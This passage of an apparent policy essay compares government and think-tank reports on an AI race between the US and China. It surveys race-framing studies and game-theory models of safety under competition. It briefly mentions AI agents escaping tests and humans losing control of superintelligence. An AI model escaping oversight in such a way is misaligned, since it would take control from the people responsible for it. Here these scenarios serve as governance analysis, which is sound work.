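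Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Without substantial Republican support, the new majority can therefore investigate AI companies much more easily than it can compel them to act.

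Some cooperation between the parties already exists. In November, members of both parties launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to help write AI bills and assess incidents in which an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to avoid losing jurisdiction.

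#### Bills that would make oversight binding

The FRONTIER Act is the accord's closest counterpart in Congress. It covers internal risk management, company governance and independent evaluation, so it would write into law much of what the six companies promised. Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Politico reported in November that she was reworking it and might go ahead without him, because he had not yet agreed to the changes.

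Trahan's new version of the bill would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for cases where AI does most of the work of developing its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The accord doesn't mention this danger. Without Obernolte, the bill would have no Republican co-author, and Democrats can't override a veto alone. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

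Congress may restrict which chips China can buy before it decides what American developers must do. Members of both parties, including Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, which usually passes by the end of the year. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one proposal described by Lau and colleagues, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Support grew after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. House records also showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May.

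States may also act before Washington does. Democrats flipped six governorships and will hold 30. Under Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, federal law would override only state AI laws that are less strict, so states could still require more of developers than Congress does.

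## What the reports share and where they differ

Here are the eight cases, set against the same five questions.

| Case | Money | Decisions kept for people | The rival | What the authors would limit | What became of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 plan and its successors | Target sizes for the industry; no public budget | None named | "International competition"; no country named | Products and services, through registration and assessment | Later plans continued it and stressed adoption |
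| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | $40 billion a year for research, with requests listed by agency | Nuclear launch; "human judgment" at some stage in other uses of force | China, "determined to win" | Exports of chipmaking machines, some investment and research ties | Congress enacted parts |
| Gladstone's plan, 2024 | No figure in the summary | Whether a company may train or release a large model | Mainly competing companies | Training compute, chip exports, perhaps open weights | No licensing agency or compute cap |
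| US-China Commission, 2024–2026 | No figure for the AGI programme | None in the 2024 proposal | China, supposedly racing to AGI | Chip exports; later, AI models in sensitive uses | Little sign of an AGI programme |
| Britain, 2023–2026 | Clifford: twentyfold more public computing, no total cost | Clifford: none. Lords: weapons and nuclear command | Several countries, including allies | Clifford: very little. Committees: high-risk systems, even AGI | Ministers endorsed Clifford's plan and promised no AI bill |
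| America's AI Action Plan, 2025 | No dollar figures | None | China, in a race for "global dominance" | Chip exports, unscreened DNA orders, state AI laws | Several executive orders; state laws survive |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | No total cost | None in the public text | None named in the public text | Suppliers' restrictions and internal rules | In force |
| White House accord and task force, 2026 | No sum given | Company boards oversee audits; no compulsory halt | Foreign adversaries, according to Clayton | Nothing by law | Six companies signed; officials report in February 2027 |

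A gap in the table means more for a long document than for a short one, because a short one has less room to cover every topic. The accord is one page long and Hegseth's strategy is six, while the 2021 commission's report is about 750.

### Where the authors are precise

The reports differ in how exact they are about spending and oversight. The 2021 commission priced its programme agency by agency but let the meaning of "human judgment" vary with the circumstances. Most of the others give no total for spending. Gladstone was more exact about oversight, with example thresholds for training compute but no budget in the summary.

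The reports generally use numbers for what their writers most want to happen. Chinese officials set percentage targets for the spread of smart devices but none for safety testing. Hegseth gave his department 30 days to field a new commercial model but didn't ask anyone to count errors. Clifford wanted more computing power and specified how much. Gladstone wanted to restrain training and gave numbers for those restraints.

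### Human control

The reports that discuss both nuclear and other weapons, including those of the 2021 commission and the House of Lords committee, make firmer commitments about nuclear weapons. The United States and China later agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most of the other reports do not reserve any military decision for humans.

Much of the difference arises because a nuclear pledge changes little in practice, whereas a rule that a person must approve every drone strike would change how an army fights.

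Outside the armed forces, the strictest human control the reports propose is over whether a system may be built or sold. The Gladstone report recommends that officials license large training runs, and the British human rights committee wanted a regulator to approve high-risk systems in advance. Neither the US nor the British government has agreed.

### Shared measures, different reasons

Nearly all the competition-centred reports include some safety measures. The exceptions are the US-China Commission's few lines on AGI and the public text of the Pentagon strategy. A chapter on safety is therefore weak evidence of a report's priorities. A test result that would stop a new model would be stronger evidence, but none of the competition-centred reports specifies one. Gladstone and two British committees did want a public body with the power to stop a model.

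In the United States, the 2021 commission, Gladstone, the US-China Commission and the White House all wanted export controls. Some wanted them to keep a lead, while Gladstone wanted them to gain time for regulation. These supporters could disagree if China offered to open its data centres to inspectors in return for chips. The British committees based their proposals on domestic law, since Britain doesn't control the supply of advanced chips.

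The reports also differ on what AI will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes three forecasts. In the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves the economy and the balance of power recognisable.

The first two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether anyone can control it, which helps explain why Gladstone and the US-China Commission gave nearly opposite advice eight months apart. China's "AI Plus" policy and America's AI Action Plan are closer to the replacement doctrine because they mostly promote use of the technology. Better intelligence about China would not settle which forecast is right.

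### Counting race language in the news

*Mainframes*, an August 2020 report from the Georgetown research centre CSET, examines more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It looks for a "competition frame", defined as describing AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Writers mostly used the frame to explain the world, and less often to call for change or to criticise the frame itself.

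In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 3,207 of these used any of the four frames they were tracking. Competition was the most common frame, with 1,702 occurrences, followed by AI taking jobs (688), AI creating enormous wealth (670) and killer robots (480).

The software recorded a competition frame when a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it misses texts that mention AI in one sentence and the race in the next. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 competition frames, or about 30%. Many of those releases may have been about competition between companies rather than countries.

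#### Teaching software to find the frame

Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, tried to automate the work without relying on a fixed list of phrases. Human coders first labelled about 19,000 articles that CSET had supplied. The software then worked in stages:

1. It searched each article for a mention of AI and dropped those without one.
2. It turned the remaining articles into lists of numbers that represent their wording and meaning. A classifier trained on the human labels used these numbers to decide whether an article contained the frame.
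3. It repeated the decision for each paragraph of an article that did.
4. It marked the words that expressed the frame.

Articles without the frame outnumbered those with it by about 14 to 1, so a classifier that labeled every article as lacking the frame would be right about 93% of the time. Ghosh and Loustaunau therefore also measured how many of the articles with the frame each classifier identified, and how many it flagged wrongly. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, identified the most articles with the frame but produced too many false positives.

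Human coders found the race frame in 649 of 9,984 AI articles (6.5%), compared with about 1.4% for the keyword search. The coded articles came from LexisNexis, the news database that Imbrie and colleagues also used. The samples and years differ, so the keyword search did not necessarily miss four-fifths of the cases, but its figure is probably a good deal too low.

The human labels aren't perfect either. Two coders working independently agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs. Only about 7% of the paragraphs contained the frame, so two people who each marked 7% at random would also agree about 87% of the time. If the published 87% is a simple percentage of all paragraphs, it is weak evidence that the coders could reliably locate the frame. The coding guide was also broad enough to count a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in speech-processing competitions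 as a frame.

### Studies of the strategies themselves

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including China's 2017 plan, grouping recurring themes and studying how they fitted together. All four governments made much the same argument, that AI is inevitable, the country needs it to compete, the outcome is uncertain, and leaders must therefore act. Even a German strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow".

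Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the story is contradictory, because leaders first describe AI as unstoppable and then offer to steer it. The futures they promise also differ. German officials emphasised manufacturing and ethics, French ones human flourishing, American ones free enterprise, and Chinese ones social order. Interpreting documents this way can identify an argument that never uses the word "race". But other readers might group the themes differently, and a sample of four powerful countries can't show what most governments write.

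*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, compares 81 official American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023. It treats each government's account as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot. The American plot was about winning the race, or at least not losing it. The Chinese plot was about catching up and becoming a leading AI power by 2030, with the United States implicitly in front. EU officials accepted being one leader among several. The documents predate most of the cases here, but the American plot still fits the 2025 Action Plan.

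The broadest comparison is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They found 95 countries with a national AI strategy, set aside texts that were unavailable or not in English, and coded 74 strategies. They read the strategies once to build a list of goals, methods and principles, and again to record whether each strategy contained each item.

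| Item | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |
| Focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |

It is therefore common for governments to want to lead in AI, but unusual for them to treat it as a matter of national security. The American reports emphasise one dangerous rival, so they are poor guides to how most governments write about AI. Faveri and Bhasin caution that the national security figure may be low because some countries put military AI in separate defence strategies.

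The gap between ethics and regulation suggests that many governments promise good behaviour without saying how they will enforce it. However, a report can score 1 for a single sentence on a subject or for a chapter, so the figures do not measure how much any government cares about either subject.

#### Newer automated studies

Two other studies from 2026 used software to classify policy documents. One of them, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, scored 91 model policies and then 883 documents from the AGORA collection. Texts labelled "safety" also scored substantially on national security and civil rights, and texts about "competition" overlapped with industrial policy. These overlaps support the idea that the two camps share measures. But "competition" in that study often means antitrust and consumer protection, so the result provides little evidence about rivalry with China.

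*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a classifier trained to compare pairs of Chinese policy directives and applies it to AI policy up to 2024. The classifier found 1,147 expansions of earlier policy and 86 restrictions under Xi Jinping, compared with 36 expansions and 10 restrictions under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. These counts fit the growth-centred plans of 2017 and 2025 better than the common picture of constant tightening. They don't show that China regulates AI lightly, since one binding rule on generative AI can matter more than a hundred local promotion schemes. The classifier was right in eight of the ten cases checked from a separate set of newer documents, but that test is too small to settle much.

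### What counting words cannot show

Counting how often people use race language doesn't measure how seriously they take it, because the count rises with each repetition even if the language is losing its force. In January 2026 a House committee chairman said the United States was in an AI arms race with China, and Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) called the remark routine. That same month Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried that people kept repeating the phrase without having a strategy.

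A keyword search also counts articles that deny there is an arms race. It misses governments that compete without saying so, as China does in "AI Plus", or that put the sensitive part in a classified annex.

A strategy's wording also does not show what a government carries out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which studied strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, warns that such texts often promise more than governments can soon deliver. It coded attention to risk separately from practical detail such as monitoring and enforcement. That distinction would be useful for other reports too. Clifford's plan and the human rights committee's report both mention AI safety, but only the committee wanted a regulator that could order a product off the market.

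### How mandates shape conclusions

The reports' emphasis tends to reflect the task each body was given. The US-China Commission was created to study a rival, and finding that China hardly mattered would weaken the case for keeping the commission. A human rights committee likewise looks for threats to human rights and usually finds some. In Britain, ministers asked an entrepreneur to identify opportunities and received 50 recommendations for growth. Twenty months later, the human rights committee called for bans.

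This reduces what a reader can learn from the fact that a body reached its conclusions, though it doesn't make them wrong. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that China is close to overtaking the United States. A warning from a commission that would give one 95% of the time if this were true and 90% of the time if it were false raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. The same warning from a body that would give it 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false raises the probability to 80%. A predictable author can still supply good evidence, which readers should judge separately.

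Conclusions are more informative when they go against the mandate of the body that reached them. The Commons business committee exists to examine business policy, yet it wanted a regulator able to pause high-risk training. The US-China Commission's 2024 chapter found that the United States led the world in AI models, a finding that is more persuasive because the commission was asking for a crash programme.

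#### Who gains from the race

Critics claim that people promote the idea of an AI race between the US and China because they profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* finds the same rhetoric in debates on antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy, and argues that it presents companies and their products as strategic national assets.

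Politicians also use the argument. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. A company that wanted fewer rules for commercial reasons would welcome this approach.

A claim can be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. *Transformer* itself concedes that some promoters of the story are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Industry's interests also conflict, since tighter export controls reduce a chipmaker's sales but protect a model developer from a Chinese competitor. Advocates of restraint have interests too, since Gladstone was paid to study the risks it had warned about.

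The US-China Commission had the same mandate when it argued for chip controls as when it called for a race to AGI, so its interests can't explain why the first argument had much better evidence. An institution's interests are a good reason to check its evidence more closely, but its arguments should be judged on that evidence.

### Which advice governments took

| Kind of measure | Who asked for it | Position in late 2026 | Reason to doubt a report's influence |
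|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports | All the American bodies above except the Pentagon and the accord's signatories | In force since 2022, with later changes | Many officials and members of Congress wanted them too |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 2021 commission, House of Lords committee | Stated by the United States, China and Britain | It was already American policy |
| Government testing of frontier models | Clifford, the White House, others | Under way in both countries, without a general legal duty on developers | Both institutes existed before the 2025 plans |
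| Crash programme for AGI | US-China Commission | No sign of one | Not applicable |
| Power to license or halt a model | Gladstone, two British committees | Not adopted in either country | Not applicable |

Governments have mostly adopted measures that officials could carry out under existing powers or that mainly burdened foreigners. They have been slowest to adopt measures that need a new law and bind their own leading companies. They also did not take up the most ambitious competitive proposal, the race to AGI, so they have not simply favored competition over restraint.

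Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, find that federal AI spending is rising sharply and remains centred on the Defense Department. They think the contracts support the Action Plan's emphasis on faster innovation, though they describe the government as still experimenting. The 2021 commission wanted about four-fifths of new research money to go to civilian work. Federal spending does not appear to follow that recommendation, though the comparison is loose because contracts differ from research grants.

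A high adoption rate can even be a sign of little influence. Clifford's advice went to the ministers who had chosen him, and Hegseth's strategy was an order. Outside authors can also raise their adoption rate by recommending what officials already plan to do. A committee that asks for something unwelcome will look like a failure for years, even if it changes what legislators are willing to consider.

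Showing that a report influenced policy requires evidence that officials would have acted differently without it. The best candidate is the annual reporting duty that Congress attached to the 2021 commission's recommendations, which could not have existed without the commission. The evidence is much weaker for chip controls, the measure with the widest support, because so many people were asking for them that they cannot be credited to any single report.

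## Whether racing weakens oversight

Writers who emphasise restraint claim that a race makes each side take risks it would otherwise refuse. Those who emphasise competition answer that a country must get ahead before it can be careful. Neither claim holds in every kind of race, and simple arithmetic shows what each depends on.

### An illustration with two rivals

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two equally capable countries, A and B, are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and each can work carefully or fast. If a careful country wins, its system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If a fast country wins, the chance is 20%. When both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. A fast country beats a careful one 80% of the time.

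Each country values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at *v*, and a disaster at 0. Suppose A goes fast and B is careful. A wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and B wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so A's expected payoff is 64 + 0.19*v*.

| Choices | A's payoff if *v* = 20 | A's payoff if *v* = 80 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 57 | 85.5 | 5% |
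| A fast, B careful | 67.8 | 79.2 | 17% |
| A careful, B fast | 31.8 | 70.2 | 17% |
| Both fast | 48 | 72 | 20% |

When *v* is 20, A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 67.8 points instead of 57, and if B goes fast, A gets 48 instead of 31.8. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 48, although both would get 57 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and trust alone doesn't help, because A gains 10.8 points by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. An agreement would need enforcement. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 21.6 points to deter it.

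When *v* is 80, neither country gains by rushing if the other is careful. But mutual haste is also stable, because a country that slows down alone gets 70.2 instead of 72. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A does better by being careful if it thinks there is at least a 22% chance that B will be careful.

At *v* = 60, A would need to be about 92% sure that B will be careful. Below about 58 no amount of trust is enough, and above 87.5 being careful is always the better choice. Much therefore depends on how a report describes the rival's victory. Clifford hoped Britain would be one of several winners, which implies a high *v*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which implies a very low one. Someone who believes that should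 want enforcement or victory, and will find appeals to mutual trust naive.

Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. The example shows how sensible people could accept such a risk. With *v* at 20 and B going fast, A would do better by going fast even if its own system had a 52% chance of causing a disaster, because B will probably win if A holds back, and A sees little value in B winning.

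In the example, each country makes one choice, knows all the odds and can't respond to what the other does. The example leaves out war, the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, and companies, which do most of the building. The result also depends on how much going fast improves a country's chance of winning. If a fast country beat a careful one only 60% of the time, mutual care would be stable even with *v* at 20, because a country that switched to going fast would get 55.6 instead of 57.

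### Models with more than two speeds

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which any number of teams each choose a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding a disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two countries with *v* = 20 have an enmity of 0.8.

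Teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and skimping on safety helps a team little. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If nobody knows how able any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams would take every precaution, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% risk of disaster. Reducing the number of teams usually helps, which is an argument for merging laboratories. A national project that merged the American laboratories might lower the risk at home but alarm China into going faster.

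When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's safety level is instead its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses 0.6. The second team could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to compete. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by competing.

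Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 0.5, μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Half enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

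In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. Public knowledge is often the most dangerous case, because teams that can see a close rival take fewer safety precautions in order to beat it, but this is not so when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

#### Luck and information

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to an earlier model in which the highest score always wins, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. It calls a race "decisive" when a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Under its formula, an advantage of 0.1 gives the better performer a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 20.

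More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Luck also changes the advice about secrecy, making public knowledge of both sides' abilities safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that find they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger from states that find they are close. In one example, private knowledge becomes the safer option above a decisiveness of about 6, where an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

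They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. That matters for AI because a company's agents can escape from a test even if the company isn't in the lead.

In the newest of these models, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two rival companies can watch each other and react. Each can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

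What happens depends on how large that danger is:

- At low risk, both companies race.
- At middling risk, racing and pacing can each be stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- At high risk, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

For instance, suppose that racing together would increase both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If both slow to the pace of safety research, each loses five percentage points of growth, but both are better off if racing would carry an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. Whether they hold back also depends on what one could gain by pulling ahead of the other.

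Secrecy does harm because the longer a company can hide a new system before releasing it, the more attractive cheating becomes. If it can hide the system for six months, it can go at full speed while its competitor keeps to half speed, and gain the equivalent of three months' racing before anyone notices.

These results about information are compatible because they address different questions. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams learn how able their rivals are before making a one-time choice. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a company can see its competitor speed up in time to respond. A government could therefore reasonably want inspectors to check how fast a rival is moving while being wary of publishing a ranking of the best models. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who measures a training run also learns something about who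 is ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model fits governments less well. The companies in it care only about profit and know how large the danger is, whereas governments disagree about the danger and may care more about beating a rival than about growth.

#### Dangerous laggards

In the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as Hatz's review mentioned. But if the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind, and the danger falls once it draws level.

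An American policy of keeping China behind but still in contention could therefore produce the most dangerous situation. Export controls fit that description if they slow Chinese developers without stopping them. A supporter of the controls could reply that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, so it has less reason to take risks to reach it.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a modest improvement in safety can leave everyone worse off. For the two countries in the illustration, mutual care is stable when *v* is 80 and carries a 5% risk of disaster. If researchers halve the danger of going fast, from 20% to 10%, a fast country facing a careful one gets 87.2, more than the 85.5 from mutual care. Both countries then go fast, and the risk of disaster doubles to 10%. Safety research is still worth doing, and cutting the danger of going fast to 4% would have made everyone safer.

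Some experimental evidence supports the worry that laggards in a race will neglect safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. They responded mainly to their position, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. The result may not carry over to governments, because the participants, unlike a defence ministry, had no advisers or voters to answer to.

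#### What would remain without a race

Competition can't fully explain weak precautions, because a company could neglect safety even if it had no competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to go fast into impatience for future profits, harm to other people that a laboratory doesn't have to pay for, and the contest to be first. An agreement between rivals deals mainly with the contest. Other measures, such as liability rules, would still be needed to make companies pay for the harm.

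These models don't measure how dangerous AI is. They take the danger as an input, either as a single value or a range, and calculate how people would respond. The results support the claim that racing can weaken safety, particularly when rivals are hostile and cutting corners helps them win, but they also show that racing doesn't always have this effect.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

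In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. They warn that developers may neglect safety and governance and that the risk of conflict may grow. They also consider other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate. Han, who models incentives in technology races, likewise warns that people who believe in the race may cut corners whether or not it is real.

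The illustration suggests how this could happen even if no one builds a new laboratory. If leaders persuade A's government that B's victory is worth 60 and not 80, A needs to be 92% confident that B will be careful, up from 22%, before it will be careful itself. B's government also hears what A's leaders say and becomes less sure that A will be careful. Two governments that began with enough trust for both to be careful could end up in a race, each with good reason to think that the other was racing.

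Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in his May 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he lists assumptions behind the strongest version of the race, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that AI might plausibly reach such a point. So his case against the race story doesn't depend on a decisive lead being impossible, and defenders of racing can't dismiss it by saying he underestimates the technology.

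The missile race of the late 1950s is a useful historical case. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own.

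Khrushchev's boasts clearly made the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union worse, but the two countries were already enemies and the Soviet missile programme was real. The comparison with AI therefore better supports the modest claim that exaggeration can speed up a rivalry than the claim that talk alone can start one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer three more cases. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the contest was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have agreed not to build them. All four cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

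The effect of talking about a race is hard to separate from the effect of an actual race, since politicians talk most about a race when they think they are in one. The *Falling Behind* experiment doesn't separate the two, because its players really were ahead or behind. To isolate the effect of the language, researchers would need to describe AI development to some people as a race, give others the same facts in neutral language, and compare how much risk each group would accept.

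Election polls also provide little evidence on whether racing weakens oversight. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters could have given that answer because they were angry about a nearby data centre or because they were afraid of losing to China.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

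The best competition-centred reply accepts much of this. It argues that a country with a narrow lead can't risk slowing down, so it should get far enough ahead that it can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the idea furthest in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines* quotes his proposal to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on who may have the technology.

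Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this reply some support, since the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. But the lead has to be large. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, discusses what the leader does with the time. It uses a simple picture of AI safety from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and when the research doesn't keep up, somebody has to hold development back. Racing weakens the will to do so and shortens the time in which each generation of AI can help with safety research before the next one arrives.

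Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every 12 months at a careful pace and every four months in a race. A country with an eight-month lead could give researchers the full 12 months for one generation. That would use up its lead, and it would then need an agreement with its rivals, a way to rebuild the lead, or safety research that had permanently caught up with AI development.

#### Getting a lead and recognising it

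The most dangerous part of Aschenbrenner's plan may be the period when the United States is pulling ahead. His deal comes after the outcome is clear, but before then China could see that it was losing and still have time to act. A capable rival that is falling behind is most tempted to gamble at that point, and Beijing would see the strongest case for sabotage.

The leader must also know that it is ahead. A government that follows Kuiken's advice to always expect a surprise from China can never safely conclude that it has time to spare, however large its lead. Better intelligence would help, and so would deciding in advance how much evidence of a lead is enough.

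Secrecy may not protect a lead in AI for long. Hatz describes research by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict security. Ord expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate, even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving very little time for safety work at the end. Ord therefore rejects plans that delay safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready.

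The final deal is doubtful too. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. He doesn't expect rivals to accept an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Aschenbrenner would probably answer that China would have no choice. If that is his answer, his plan relies on the threat of overwhelming power, and China has a strong reason to stop the United States from gaining that power.

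*The IAEA Solution* examines a gentler bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. When the benefit of being first is large, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. The United States could try this without first winning a race, but it would have to give China useful technology, which is nearly the opposite of current US policy.

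#### What leaders have done with a lead

The history of the first atomic test gives the reply only limited support. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, even though Germany, the rival it had feared, had surrendered in May. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them stayed worried until the test was over. The war with Japan was still going on, which gave the government another reason not to wait.

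The United States then had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and tried to use it to get an agreement. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's research on this period, when influential people seriously considered giving up the monopoly to an international body. The resulting Baruch Plan failed because of growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. This is the closest precedent for a leader using its lead to improve safety, and it shows that a lead can open negotiations that still fail.

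The missile race is a worse precedent. American officials learned in 1961 that they were well ahead, yet by 1965 the United States had gone from 40 missiles to more than 1,000. Officials had other reasons to build them, such as making sure enough would survive an attack, but learning they were ahead did not make them hold back.

Meta gave up some time when it delayed its Muse model. *The three main doctrines* quotes Amodei's earlier hope that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" over autocracies, and he now wants AI companies to slow down. These positions are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down and still lead, so it matters how large its lead is.

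Reports that focus on competition could make a much stronger case by stating when the country would give up some of its lead to allow more time for oversight. The 2021 commission wanted to stay at least two generations ahead in chips but treated this lead as an advantage to keep. Gladstone's plan did explain how the extra time should be used, but it was a plan for restraint rather than competition.

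### Which limits outsiders could check

Under an agreement to slow down, each side needs some way to see what the other is doing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Its contributors propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be hard to check, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

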